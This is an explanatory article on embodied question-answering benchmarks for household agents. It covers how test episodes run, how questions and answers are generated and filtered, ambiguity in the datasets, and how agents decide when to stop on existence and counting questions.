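# What Embodied Question-Answering Benchmarks Measure

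## What embodied question answering is and how a test runs

Embodied question answering (EQA) is a task in which an AI program answers questions about a place from what it sees while moving through it, or from a recording of such a tour. Researchers use the task to test embodied agents, which are programs that perceive a scene from their own position and can move or act in it, in simulation or as a robot. The place is usually a home, and the questions are ones a person might ask a household robot, such as whether the stove is off or how many forks are in the kitchen.

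*IQA* (Gordon, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2017) traces one run of such a test step by step. The agent starts in a simulated kitchen with the question "Is there bread in the room?" and gives "yes" and "no" roughly even odds. As it moves around the kitchen table without finding bread, the probability it assigns to "no" slowly rises. At step 39, its object detector identifies bread in the camera image and adds it to the map the agent is building. The agent doesn't answer yet, because the component that steers it is still moving it to its destination. At step 45, control returns to the planning component, which reads the map. The probability of "yes" jumps to nearly 100%, the agent answers correctly, and the test counts one success.

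### The parts of an episode

The kitchen exists only inside a simulator, a program that stores a three-dimensional model of a place, draws what a camera would show from any position in it, and computes what happens when the agent acts. For their test, Gordon and colleagues used the 30 kitchens in AI2-THOR, a simulator with 120 indoor rooms and a physics engine. They judged real-world trials too costly, slow and hard for others to reproduce.

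Each modelled place is a scene. A scene configuration is one arrangement of its movable objects, so the same kitchen can appear once with bread on the counter and once without any bread. In the training part of Gordon's dataset, IQUAD V1, a configuration holds 46 objects on average, and the agent can interact with 21 of them.

The agent perceives the scene through a single colour camera at a fixed height. In IQUAD V1, its action set (the moves available to it) consists of going forward 25 centimetres, turning 90 degrees left or right, tilting the camera 30 degrees up or down, and opening or closing an object in view. If several objects in view could be opened or closed, the simulator picks the one closest to the centre of the image. An action can fail, for example if a table blocks the agent's path or the cabinet it tries to open is more than a metre away.

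An episode is one run of the test, from the starting position to the answer. In IQUAD V1, even a wrong answer ends the episode. On questions about whether an object is present, Gordon's system took 318 steps per episode on average, while a small sample of people needed about 58. The answer set is the list of permitted answers, such as "yes" and "no" for the bread question or a choice of numbers for a counting question. The score is accuracy, the share of episodes in which the agent's top-ranked answer matches the stored one.

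*Explore until Confident* (Ren, Clark and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark HM-EQA, defines a scenario more formally as ξ = (e, T, g⁰, q, y), where e is the scene, T the maximum number of time steps, g⁰ the robot's initial position and orientation, q the question and y the correct answer. The agent may stop at any step up to T. Ren and colleagues set T to three times the square root of the floor area, which gives 30 steps for a home of 100 square metres and about 85 for one of 800. Their step is much larger than Gordon's because the robot travels up to three metres between steps. Step counts from different benchmarks therefore can't be compared without conversion.

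### What a photograph leaves out

Computer-vision researchers had worked for some years on visual question answering, in which a system answers questions about single pictures, before anyone put an agent in a room. *Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2017) describes the crucial difference as the earlier task's "lack of control". A system that answers questions about a photograph gets a fixed view, so if the fridge door hides the milk, the system can't move the door. Video doesn't give the system control either, because the camera's path is fixed.

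An embodied agent chooses what it sees. This makes the task harder, because most paths through a house lead to nothing useful, but it also lets the agent step around an obstacle or find a better angle. Das and colleagues noticed that the shortest path to an object does not always end at a good view of it, and some agents that took other routes answered more accurately than a system given frames from the shortest path. The agent must also judge when it has seen enough, which a system answering questions about a photograph does not have to do. If it stops too early it guesses, and if it stops too late it wastes steps, so Ren and colleagues devoted half of their method to the stopping rule.

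### Where the task came from

Two groups proposed the task independently in late 2017, with different aims. Das and colleagues, at Georgia Tech and Facebook AI Research, wanted to know whether a question could serve as a navigation goal. Their standard example is "What color is the car?" The agent starts somewhere in a house and cannot see a car, so it has to infer that cars stand in garages and then find a route outside. At test time it has only its camera and no floor plan. Das and colleagues defined nine question types but used four in the first release, EQA v1: which room an object is in, what colour it is, what colour it is in a named room, and what stands on, above, below or next to it. Each of these concerns a single target object, so the shortest path to that object can serve as a demonstration for training. They left questions about existence and number, the main types in Gordon's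 dataset, for later. In the conference version, Das and colleagues (2018) called the dataset "a test for a curriculum of capabilities", to which others could add harder question types.

Gordon and colleagues, mainly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, focused more on having the agent act on the scene. To say whether the household needs milk, a robot has to go to the fridge, open it and look. Their agent works in one room at a time instead of a whole house, but the room has doors and drawers, and what the agent should do depends on the question. To test that dependence, they withheld the question from the planning component and gave it only to the answering component. Accuracy fell to chance, the level expected from picking uniformly among the answer choices.

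### Exploring, remembering, opening

*OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, 2024) later split the task into two forms. In active EQA, the agent receives a question and a simulator set to a starting state, and must explore before it answers. In episodic-memory EQA, it receives the question and a history of observations, and answers from that history without exploring. The active form was intended for mobile robots. The episodic-memory form suits smart glasses, which cannot explore on their own but may have recorded where their owner left the keys.

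OpenEQA has 1,636 questions in the episodic-memory form and reuses 557 of them in the active form. In the active form, the agent starts where the recorded tour started, so a route to the answer is known to exist. Researchers can use the shared questions to separate exploring from answering, because the episodic-memory form requires no exploring. By the standard that Das and colleagues set in 2017, however, the episodic-memory form counts as video question answering, because an agent given a recorded tour doesn't control its view.

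The benchmark in *Answering Without Arriving* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) fits neither form neatly. The agent has to walk to a target object in a simulated house, and only afterwards gets four questions about things along a reference route to that target. It chooses its own movements, as in active EQA, but its aim is to reach the target rather than to answer questions. If it takes a different route, it may never come across what the questions are about. Garg and colleagues still score those questions, arguing that a deployed system would face the same outcome.

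Benchmarks also differ in whether the agent can change its surroundings. The agent can open and close objects in IQUAD V1 but can only move around in EQA v1. Majumdar and colleagues also restricted OpenEQA to navigation "for simplicity". A navigation-only test can include a question about the contents of a fridge only if the fridge is already open.

Part of the reason is how people make scenes. *A Survey of Embodied AI* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between scenes that designers assemble from 3D models and scenes scanned from real buildings. Each object in an assembled scene is a separate item, so it is easy to give a cupboard a hinge. A scan looks more like a real home, and an agent's performance should carry over better from it to the physical world. But a scan is closer to a single rigid surface, so designers who want realism have mostly given up moving parts such as hinged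 doors.

### The main benchmarks

*Memory-Centric Embodied Question Answer* (Zhai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces MT-HM3D, whose questions involve several objects in different places, such as whether the kitchen table is bigger than the one in the study. By the paper's count, the questions average 3.66 objects, compared with 2.87 in HM-EQA and 2.53 in OpenEQA. *Beyond the Destination* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces EXPRESS-Bench, which stores a full route with each question and checks the answer against the agent's final view.

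| Benchmark | Described by | Scenes | Questions | Question types | Answer format | Does the agent explore? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQA v1 (2017) | Das and colleagues | SUNCG, synthetic houses | 5,281 in the paper; about 9,000 as released | location, colour, colour in a room, preposition | one of 172 fixed answers | yes, moves only |
| IQUAD V1 (2017) | Gordon and colleagues | AI2-THOR, synthetic kitchens | 78,720 | existence, counting, spatial relation | multiple choice | yes, moves and opens things |
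| OpenEQA (2024) | Majumdar and colleagues | ScanNet videos and HM3D scans of real places | 1,636 | object, attribute, state, location, spatial reasoning, function, world knowledge | free text | for 557 questions; a recorded tour for all |
| HM-EQA (2024) | Ren and colleagues | HM3D scans | 500 | identification, counting, existence, state, location | four options | yes, moves only |
| MT-HM3D (2025) | Zhai and colleagues | HM3D scans | 1,587 | comparison, relationship, counting, attribute | multiple choice | yes, moves only |
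| EXPRESS-Bench (2025) | Jiang and colleagues | HM3D scans | 2,044 | state, knowledge, location, attribute, counting, existence, object | free text | yes, moves only |
| ProcTHOR benchmark (2026) | Garg and colleagues | ProcTHOR, computer-generated houses | 800 in the test set | existence, counting, room, order, persistence, presence change, whole-route count, rooms visited | two to four options | yes, but towards a separate target |

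Datasets of different sizes have circulated under the name EQA v1. The 2017 paper lists 5,281 questions in 767 houses, *Walking with MIND* (2019) describes a copy with 8,887 questions in 774 houses, and *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2018) reports 8,985 questions. Two published scores on "EQA v1" may therefore come from different test sets.

A benchmark with many questions may also cover few places. IQUAD V1 has by far the most questions in the table but only 30 rooms. *EviSeek* (2026) reports that EXPRESS-Bench has 2,044 questions across 174 scenes. Four of the seven benchmarks draw on HM3D, a collection of 1,000 scanned buildings, so good results on all four are weaker evidence of generality than good results on four benchmarks with unrelated buildings would be. They remain in use. *EmbodiedBrain* (2026), a system from November 2026, was compared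 with its rivals on HM-EQA, MT-HM3D and EXPRESS-Bench.

A companion study, *Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?* (2026), sorts the ProcTHOR benchmark's eight question types into two groups. The 291 "route" questions in the test set are about when the agent saw things, for instance whether the sink came into view before the houseplant. The other 509 are "set" questions, which are about what was where.

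### Training scenes and test scenes

Most of these datasets are divided so that developers can train a system on a training split, often tune it on a validation split, and report its score on a test split that they did not use for either. The unit of the split determines what is new in the test data. Das and colleagues divided EQA v1 by house, so no house appears in more than one split. Garg and colleagues also split by house, with 1,359 houses for training, 151 for validation and 53 for testing.

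Gordon and colleagues trained their system on 25 kitchens and tested it on five new ones, the "unseen" condition. They also tested it in the 25 training kitchens after moving the objects and writing new questions, the "seen" condition. On existence questions, the system scored only about five percentage points lower in the unseen kitchens. However, the 1,920 unseen test questions cover just five kitchens, with 384 questions each, so a single kitchen with an awkward layout could shift the result.

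EQA v1 uses different houses for training and testing, but almost all the test questions are repeated from training. Anand and colleagues found that all but six of the 933 test questions also occur word for word in the training set. A system could therefore enter a new house already knowing the usual answer to a question.

The newer benchmarks mostly test vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text. Developers often run VLMs without further training, so a training split matters less. It matters again when someone adapts a model to the benchmark, as Ren and colleagues did in one experiment with 300 of the 500 HM-EQA scenarios, keeping 200 for the test. Since the 500 scenarios come from 267 scenes, anyone who repeats this should check that no scene appears in both the training and test sets.

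### A score and the ability behind it

A finished run shows what share of an agent's answers matched the stored ones for a particular set of questions and scenes. We can infer from this score that the agent can search a home, recognise what it finds and remember it only if the agent is unlikely to have got the same score in other ways. Garg and colleagues point out that a correct answer can also come from the wording of the question, the name of the room or the answer choices. As early as 2018, Anand and colleagues found that a program that read only the questions matched or beat most of the agents then published on EQA v1. Zhai and colleagues concede that a model may answer MT-HM3D questions without using what it found while exploring, and that the usual measures can misjudge such cases.

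Wrong answers are no easier to interpret. Das and colleagues pointed out that when an agent miscounts the rooms with chairs, it may have misunderstood the question, failed to recognise a chair, taken a wrong turn or lost count, and the score is the same in every case. An accuracy figure alone cannot establish construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In the bread episode, an agent that stood still and always answered "yes" would have earned the same point, but Gordon and colleagues published the trace, which shows that the probability of "yes" rose only after the detector had found the bread.

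## Generating questions and answers from scenes

How a benchmark produces its questions and stored answers affects whether an agent can score well by always answering "yes". EQA v1 and IQUAD V1 used a program to generate both from a list of what each scene contained. Later benchmarks used vision-language models or people instead, to get questions that a resident might ask, but had less control over which answers came up and how often.

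### From a list of objects to a question

Das and colleagues took the houses for EQA v1 from SUNCG, a collection of more than 45,000 home models that people had designed with an online tool. Each room and object in a model has a label, such as "kitchen" or "sofa". The question generator uses these annotations and no images. Das and colleagues kept only houses that all three of the collection's human checkers had judged realistic, with an internal area of 300 to 800 square metres and at least one kitchen, living room, dining room and bedroom. They also merged labels that people would confuse, so that "teapot" and "coffee kettle" both became "kettle". The questions can refer to 12 kinds of room and 50 kinds of object.

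Each question type has a functional program, a chain of simple operations that each work on the output of the one before. The programs use four main operations. "Select" fetches a list of rooms or objects. "Unique" keeps only those that occur exactly once. "Blacklist" removes objects that make bad questions of that type because they are tiny (a switch), transparent (a glass) or vaguely named (a "decoration"). "Query" puts the remaining names into a template, a fixed sentence with slots.

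Take an invented house with a kitchen, a living room, a bathroom and two bedrooms. The living room contains two sofas, a television and a light switch, and there is a piano in one of the bedrooms. The existence program runs as follows:

1. Select (rooms) returns the kitchen, the living room, the bathroom and both bedrooms.
2. Unique (rooms) drops the bedrooms, because "the bedroom" could mean either of them.
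3. Select (objects) returns the contents of the remaining rooms. For the living room, these are two sofas, the television and the switch.
4. Blacklist removes the switch.
5. Query fills the template and produces "Is there a sofa in the living room?" and "Is there a television in the living room?"

The answer to both is "yes". This chain can only produce "yes" questions because it starts from objects that are in the house. Das and colleagues added the "no" questions in a separate step. If an object is missing from a room in this house but present in the same kind of room in another house, the generator asks about it. For example, if another living room in the dataset has a piano, the invented house also gets "Is there a piano in the living room?", with the answer "no". That is a good question here because an agent may pass the piano in the bedroom and has to remember which room it was in.

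The count program starts the same way and ends with "How many sofas in the living room?" The generator runs the program on the house's annotations, finds two sofas and stores "2" as the answer. The program can't generate a question about the number of beds in the bedroom, because step 2 has removed both bedrooms. "How many bedrooms in the house?" comes from a shorter program that skips the "unique" step, because it has to count duplicates.

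As described, the count program never produces an answer of zero, because Das and colleagues added absent objects only to existence questions and to "logical" questions about two objects. They also left out high counts, which they considered too tedious for people. The conference paper excludes counts of five or more, while the supplement excludes only counts above five. The answer to a "how many" question is therefore a number from one to either four or five, which makes it easier to guess than the wording suggests.

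The nine question types differ mainly in what has to be unique before the generator may ask:

| Question type | Template | Only room of its kind? | Only object of its kind? | In EQA v1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | What room is the [object] located in? | no room named | yes, in the house | yes |
| Colour | What color is the [object]? | no room named | yes, in the house | yes |
| Colour in a room | What color is the [object] in the [room]? | yes | yes, in the room | yes |
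| Preposition | What is [on/above/below/next to] the [object] in the [room]? | yes | yes, in the room | yes |
| Existence | Is there a [object] in the [room]? | yes | no | no |
| Logical | Is there a [A] and a [B] in the [room]? | yes | no | no |
| Count | How many [objects] in the [room]? | yes | no | no |
| Room count | How many [rooms] in the house? | no | no object named | no |
| Distance | Is the [A] closer to the [B] than to the [C] in the [room]? | yes | yes, in the room | no |

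EQA v1 uses the four question types that suited its training method, in which the agent first learned to copy the shortest path to a single target object. The agent started ten steps from the target, and Das and colleagues moved the start ten steps further back in each round of training. The other types fit this method badly. When the answer to "Is there a piano in the living room?" is "no", there is no piano to walk to, and a question about the number of bedrooms has no obvious best route. The choice of types therefore reflects what the agent could learn from in 2017 more than what a household robot should be able to answer.

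Programs of this kind can extend to several targets. A generator can produce a question about whether the dressing table in the bedroom is the same colour as the sink in the bathroom by chaining steps for going to a room, going to an object and querying its colour, then repeating them for the other room.

Generating an answer takes almost no effort, and the answer is correct whenever the annotations are. But the annotations record what is in a room, and a camera can't always make all of it out. Das and colleagues dealt with this by setting the blacklists and thresholds by hand after trying the tasks themselves.

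### The two sizes of EQA v1

The test split grew from 529 questions in the first version of EQA v1 to 933 in the later copy of 8,985 questions used in *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*. The average number of questions per house rose from about seven to between eleven and twelve, although the two published house counts, 767 and 774, are almost the same. A looser filter is an unlikely cause, because both versions of the supplement give the same thresholds. It is unclear what else changed in the generator. Anyone who reports a score on EQA v1 should also give the size of the test split.

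Das and colleagues count only 147 distinct questions among the 4,246 training questions in the dataset's first version. Each is asked in about 29 houses on average.

### Filtering out predictable answers

Das and colleagues filtered out questions that an agent could answer by memorising the usual answer. They ran the program for each filled-in question in every house where the question applied and checked the distribution of answers. The filter drops "What room is the refrigerator located in?", for example, because refrigerators are almost always in kitchens.

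The filter measures normalized entropy, a number for how evenly the answers are spread. The usual formula is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K

where pᵢ is the share of houses in which answer i is correct and K is the number of possible answers. H is 0 if the same answer is correct in every house and 1 if all the answers are equally common. Das and colleagues dropped every question with a value below 0.5. They also dropped questions that occur in fewer than four houses, because the estimate is unreliable for so few.

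Neither the paper nor its appendix gives the formula or the divisor, though. The simplest reading is that the divisor is log K, where K is the number of different answers that a question actually receives. Suppose a question has two answers, one correct in 95% of houses and the other in 5%. With logarithms to base 2, the two terms are 0.95 × 0.074 = 0.070 and 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.216, and log K is 1. H is therefore about 0.29, and the filter drops the question.

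At 89% and 11%, the terms are 0.150 and 0.350, so H is almost exactly 0.5. With real houses, the borderline case is eight out of nine, where H is 0.503 and the question stays in. A system that has learned only the most common answer to that question is right nearly nine times in ten without entering a house.

The filter is weakest for rare questions. If a question occurs in four to nine houses, a single house with a different answer is enough to keep it in the dataset. With ten or more houses, one exception is not enough, because a nine-to-one split gives an H of 0.47. A designer who wanted the more common of two answers to be correct at most 70% of the time would need a threshold of about 0.88.

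The choice of K affects which questions pass the filter. The questions in EQA v1 refer to seven kinds of room. If K were 7 for every location question, a question about a piano that was in the living room half the time and in a bedroom the other half would have an H of only 0.36. The filter would drop it, even though a guesser could do no better than a coin toss. A question whose answers spread over all seven kinds of room could still pass if the same room were correct in about 76% of houses. Anyone who reuses the filter should publish the divisor along with the threshold.

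The entropy test also changed the mix of questions. Das and colleagues report that it removed many common spatial relations because the answers were too easy to guess without exploring, and preposition questions make up only 2.9% of the first version. Later designers adopted the method. The code for *Multi-Target Embodied Question Answering* includes a script that removes questions with low entropy or without a shortest path. Yet a threshold of 0.5 only limits how lopsided the answers can be, and *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* reports that enough bias remained in EQA v1 for programs that read only the question to do well.

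### Rearranging the scene

Das and colleagues used each house as its designer had furnished it, so they could do little about a predictable question except discard it. Gordon and colleagues could move objects in their simulator. For IQUAD V1, they paired each question with several scene configurations that lead to different answers. For example, only some configurations have lettuce in the fridge, so the answer to "Is there lettuce in the fridge?" can't be predicted from the question alone.

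Each training kitchen has 1,024 pairs of question and configuration for each question type, and each test kitchen has 128. With 25 training kitchens and five test kitchens, each of the three types has 25,600 training questions and 640 test questions.

This is a stronger remedy than filtering, because a designer who can take the milk out of the fridge can keep the question about milk in the fridge, which someone might ask a household robot. Knowledge of ordinary homes also stays useful. Gordon and colleagues wanted to defeat rules such as "apples are always in the fridge", but they still expected their agent to learn that apples are often there. An agent that knows this will check the fridge early, but it can't answer reliably without checking.

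How evenly the answers are balanced depends on the question type. For yes-or-no questions, "different answers" can only mean that both yes and no occur. For counting questions, Gordon and colleagues do not say whether each number is correct equally often, so anyone using the dataset would need to tabulate the answers before using chance level as the baseline.

This control comes with narrow language. The whole dataset has a vocabulary of 70 words, and the questions come from templates that Gordon and colleagues wrote in advance. They left more varied questions, written by people, to future work. The method also needs objects that a program can move, so it is hard to apply to a scanned home, where designers cannot easily produce a second version of the kitchen without the lettuce.

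### Questions written by models

Ren and colleagues wanted scanned homes and more natural questions. They considered earlier questions, such as what colour the coffee table was, too simple. For HM-EQA, they gave GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading VLM, twelve random views from inside a scan and three sets of examples they had written themselves, and the model wrote questions and answers for the scene.

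Ren and colleagues deleted two kinds of question from the results. Some were about large, obvious objects, such as the number of sofas in a living room. Others were about things that a person could not find in the views, including eyeglasses, a watering can and a remote control. The final set has 500 questions on 267 scenes. Of these, 26.0% ask where something is, 21.6% whether it is there, 20.2% what state it is in, 16.2% what kind of thing it is and 16.0% how many there are. One question, which none of the nine templates defined by Das and colleagues could produce, mentions a game of pool last night and asks whether any cues are still on the table.

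But no program can recompute the answer to such a question from a list of objects. The answer depends on what the model could see in twelve views and on how carefully a person checked it. One HM-EQA question is about where the speaker left the black suitcase. If a second black suitcase were in a room that none of the views showed, the stored answer would be only one of two correct answers.

The entropy filter doesn't help either, because it only works on questions asked in at least four houses, and a question like the one about the pool cues is asked in only one. Designers can still check how often each answer is correct across the whole set. They need to do this because Ren and colleagues used dummy options to fill up questions that had fewer than four.

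Zhai and colleagues kept more structure when they made MT-HM3D. They stitched together five to ten images from each scene and asked GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to pick related objects and write a question about them with four options. The model had to assign each question to one of four types: comparison, relationship, counting or attribute. The prompt also lists patterns to follow, such as whether one object is bigger than another in a given room. These patterns serve as suggested templates, though a prompt controls the output less tightly than a program does. They also told the model not to ask "how", but one of their examples begins "How many rooms have".

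Next, a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, checked that each question required visual input, referred to objects found indoors, and would be clear to a robot starting anywhere in the house. The published prompt for this check has a slot for the question but none for the images or the proposed answer. With only the question, a model can reject those answerable from common knowledge, but it cannot detect that the stored answer is wrong or that "the study" is ambiguous because the house has two.

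People could catch such errors only in the last stage, when they checked that each question could be answered in its scene. The quality of the 1,587 answers therefore depends heavily on these checkers, but Zhai and colleagues do not report how many there were or how many questions the checkers rejected.

### Questions written by people

People wrote all 1,636 questions in OpenEQA. In an initial trial, annotators watched recorded tours and asked what they would want to know as users of an AI assistant. Majumdar and colleagues used the results to derive seven categories, including object location, functional reasoning ("how can I cool down this room?") and world knowledge. They then asked for two questions per category for each tour, and the final set has between 213 and 263 questions in each category. Designers can thus balance the topics without a generator, but this does not balance the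 answers. People ask about what they notice, and the procedure has no step to make "yes" and "no" answers equally common.

Eight AI researchers wrote the questions, according to the supplement by Majumdar and colleagues. They are a small and unusual group to represent the owners of smart glasses and household robots. Each watched a tour and filled in a form that described the categories and gave good and bad examples. For the real rooms in the ScanNet collection, a tour was the first 30 seconds of a video that someone made while scanning the room. For the HM3D buildings, a simulated camera followed a curved path of more than ten metres and turned to look around after every metre.

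Two more people then watched the tour and either answered the question or marked it as ambiguous or unanswerable. If either of them marked it, the question was removed. For questions about where something is, each person gave two answers, because a toaster can be both to the right of the stove and to the left of the fridge. Including the original answer, each of these questions has five accepted answers.

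At least three people therefore looked at every question, the most thorough checking of any benchmark here. Such checking is slow, and IQUAD V1 has nearly fifty times as many questions. The documentation is careful but inconsistent about the number of HM3D scenes: the main paper mentions 87 and the supplement 63. A designer who wants to know how many questions share a building should count them in the released files.

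The checkers judged each question by the recorded tour. In the episodic-memory form, the agent gets the same tour, so the check is appropriate there. In the active form, the agent may enter parts of the building that the tour didn't reach. A question about "the bedroom" that was clear to a checker who saw one bedroom can be ambiguous to an agent that has found three.

### Ambiguous questions

Jiang and colleagues report that 35.6% of the questions in HM-EQA and 62.3% of those in OpenEQA are ambiguous, compared with 9.7% in their own benchmark, EXPRESS-Bench. If the figure for HM-EQA is right, 178 of its 500 questions are ambiguous. On an ambiguous question about a lamp, an agent could explore well and correctly report what it found but still be marked wrong because the stored answer refers to a different lamp.

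These rates are hard to use, however, because Jiang and colleagues give them in a single sentence and do not explain how they judged ambiguity, who did the judging or how many questions they examined. They also do not say whether the OpenEQA figure covers all 1,636 questions or only the 557 in the active form, which they used in their other experiments.

The figure for OpenEQA is especially puzzling because two people had already checked each question, and either could have rejected it as ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues must have applied a different standard. They may have considered the whole building instead of the tour. They may also have counted questions with several good answers, such as the one about the toaster, but location questions make up only about a seventh of OpenEQA and can't account for 62.3% on their own. Until someone repeats the count with a published rule and independent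 judges, the rates are a good reason to inspect a sample by hand, but they shouldn't be used as error rates to correct a score.

EXPRESS-Bench predictably does best, since its questions were screened for this fault. EXPRESS-Bench generated a route through a building, gave GPT-4o-mini the view at the end of the route, and had the model write questions about that view. Several people then reviewed the questions with a video of the route and a floor plan, added details where a reference was unclear, and passed the set to a curator for a final check. A question was kept if the building had no other room of the same kind, or if the intended room was the closest of its kind to the starting point.

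The closest-room rule determines which answer to store, but it doesn't make the question clearer to the agent. An agent asked whether the bedroom light is on has no map at the start, so it may reach a more distant bedroom first and answer correctly for that one. The "unique" operation in EQA v1 avoids this problem by excluding every question about "the bedroom" in a house that has two.

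## Existence and counting questions

A question generator looks up the answers to "Is there a mug in the kitchen?" and "How many mugs are there in the kitchen?" in the same list of objects. An agent has no such list and must search. It can answer "yes" once it finds one mug, but to answer "no" or give a number, it needs good reason to think it hasn't missed any.

### Why "no" needs more evidence than "yes"

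An agent with a reliable detector can stop and answer yes to "Is there a mug in the kitchen?" as soon as it sees one, but it can't answer no while part of the kitchen is still unseen. *What Should I Do Now?* (Gordon, Fox and Farhadi, 2019), a follow-up to IQUAD V1, builds this asymmetry into its agent's goals. When asked whether there is a bowl in a drawer, the agent reaches its goal once it has either found a bowl in a drawer or checked every drawer. How much the agent has to search depends on the place named in the question. If asked about a mug in the microwave, it only has to look there, but if asked about a mug in the room, it has to go through the microwave, the fridge and all the drawers until it finds one.

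*Knowing When to Yield* (2026) is about agents in a text-based household simulator. Under its rule, an agent may conclude that an object is not in a place only if it has inspected the place and the simulator has returned a complete list of its contents that does not include the object. An agent with a camera never gets a complete list, because a mug can stand behind a kettle, so its evidence for answering "no" varies in strength.

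Suppose that a mug is as likely to be in the kitchen as not. The agent has searched 80% of the places where it could be, and the detector recognises a mug in 90% of the cases where one is in view. If there is a mug, the agent finds it with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and misses it with a probability of 0.28. If there is no mug, the agent finds nothing, assuming that the detector never raises a false alarm. After a fruitless search, the probability that there is a mug after all is

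P(present | not found) = (0.5 × 0.28) / (0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.14 / 0.64 ≈ 0.22

An agent that answers "no" now will be wrong more than one time in five. Searching the remaining fifth of the kitchen without finding a mug reduces the chance of error to 0.09. To reduce it further, the agent must look in the same places again, because the detector misses one mug in ten. A second full search would bring the figure down to about 0.01 if its misses were independent of those in the first, but they are not independent if the agent looks from the same spot, since the kettle blocks the view both times.

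The 80% is a share of the probability, not of the floor area. If people mostly keep mugs in cupboards and the agent has left the cupboards shut, it may have covered most of the room but only half of the probability, and the chance that it has missed a mug rises to 0.35. The starting probability matters too. *MQA* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) tests a robot arm that pushes objects around in a cluttered bin to answer questions about the contents. It makes "yes" the more common answer to existence questions, because people who ask whether there is a book in the bin usually believe that there is. If the probability that there is a mug starts at 70% instead of 50%, it is still 0.40 after the 80% search.

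With these figures, an agent that answers "yes" if it has seen the object and "no" otherwise would get 72% of the "yes" questions and all of the "no" questions right, which is 86% on a balanced test. An agent that never moves and always answers "no" would also get all of the "no" questions right. Accuracy on "no" questions is therefore a poor measure on its own, and a benchmark should report it next to accuracy on "yes" questions.

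Sometimes neither "yes" nor "no" is justified. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a benchmark of questions that an agent should decline to answer, includes some that require opening or moving something when the agent can only look. Answering "no" to such a question is a guess, no matter how long the agent has explored.

### Deciding when to stop

An agent in an unfamiliar house can't calculate what share of the hiding places it has searched. The agent that Ren and colleagues built for HM-EQA relies instead on the confidence of its vision-language model. At each step, the model takes the current camera image and the question and gives a probability for each of the four answer options. It also gets a second prompt asking whether it is confident about answering from this view. The probability it gives to "yes" serves as the view's relevance score.

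Ren and colleagues found that the simplest rule, stopping as soon as the model strongly favours one answer, makes the robot stop too early, because the model gives confident answers even when the camera faces an empty wall. Stopping when the relevance is high works better but tends to waste steps. The raw relevance scores are also hard to interpret. In most episodes with a correct answer, even the most relevant view scored below 0.5.

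Ren and colleagues therefore used conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's raw confidence into a set of answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. It does so by checking how the same confidence figures behaved in cases with known answers. Each answer y gets a score at each step:

score(y) = relevance × (probability of y − 1)

The score lies between −1 and 0. It is close to −1 only if the view is relevant and the model considers the answer unlikely. If the view is irrelevant, every answer scores close to 0, so a blank wall can't rule anything out. The rule then works as follows:

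1. The robot explores 300 calibration scenarios for which the correct answers are known, and the program computes the score of the correct answer at every step.
2. For each scenario, the program keeps the lowest of these scores. This is the point at which the robot came closest to rejecting the correct answer.
3. The user chooses an error rate ε. The program sorts the 300 lowest scores from highest to lowest and takes the one at rank 301 × (1 − ε), rounded up, as the threshold. With ε = 0.2, this is the 241st score, so the correct answer never fell below the threshold in at least 241 of the 300 scenarios.
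4. In a new scenario, the robot drops every answer that scores below the threshold at any step. An answer that it has dropped stays out.
5. The robot stops when one answer is left. If it runs out of steps or has dropped every answer, it gives the model's preferred answer from the most relevant view.

One HM-EQA question is about whether the speaker left a jacket on the bench near the front door. Suppose the robot drops any answer that scores below −0.3. When the robot faces a wall, the model gives "no" a probability of 0.9, but the view's relevance is only 0.05. "Yes" scores 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.045 and is kept. Later the bench comes into view with the jacket on it. The relevance is now 0.8 and the probability of "no" is 0.1, so "no" scores 0.8 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.72 and is dropped. The robot stops once the unused options have been dropped too.

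If the bench had been empty, the rule would have eliminated "yes" just as quickly, and correctly, because the question is only about the bench. The rule works less well for a question about whether there is a jacket anywhere in the house, because the score doesn't account for how much of the house the robot has seen. The model might give the empty bench a relevance of 0.6 and "yes" a probability of 0.2. "Yes" would then score −0.48 and be eliminated while most of the house was still unseen.

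Calibration makes such mistakes rarer, since they also occur in the calibration scenarios and lower the threshold. But the guarantee is only that the correct answer is kept at an average rate of at least 1 − ε over many new scenarios of the same kind. It may be kept less often when the answer is "no" or when the robot stopped early. A guarantee for "no" questions in particular requires calibrating on them separately.

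Ren and colleagues tested the rule on the other 200 scenarios. The robot used about 71% of its allowed steps to reach a 58% success rate, compared with 85% under the relevance rule. In a home of 100 square metres, the difference is about four steps. In six scenarios with a real robot, conformal prediction and the relevance rule each led to four correct answers. Under the rule based on the model's preferred answer, the robot stopped at the first step in one scenario and answered incorrectly.

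Later agents have used both simpler and more geometric rules. In *Enter the Mind Palace* (2025), the program only prompts the model to assess whether it has enough information to answer. In *Vision to Geometry*, Cai, Kong and colleagues (2025) replaced the model's confidence with a measure of coverage. Their agent keeps a floor map of every spot that has been in view. It accepts an answer only after it has covered a set share of each relevant room, and it declares an object absent only when no unexplored area remains.

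Cai and colleagues tested this on chains of five tasks, two of which were about things that did not exist. On the question-answering chains, the full agent succeeded in 48.8% of tasks, compared with 39.1% for a version without the geometric information. That version also lacked geometric guidance on where to explore next, so the stopping rule accounts for only part of the difference. In a related navigation test, removing only the coverage check lowered success from 68.0% to 56.3%.

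The question-answering scores need a baseline. If the grader gives credit for correctly saying that something is absent, an agent that always answers "absent" would score 40%, slightly more than the version without geometry. A covered floor is also weaker evidence than a complete list of contents, because the map can show a kitchen as fully covered while its cupboards are shut.

### What counting adds

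To count objects, an agent must search as thoroughly as it would to answer "no" to an existence question. It can't stop when it finds a fork, because there may be another. The only exception is when the benchmark limits the possible counts. *Shifting the Baseline* (2018) notes that the counts in IQUAD V1 range from 0 to 3, so an agent that has learned this range can stop at the third fork.

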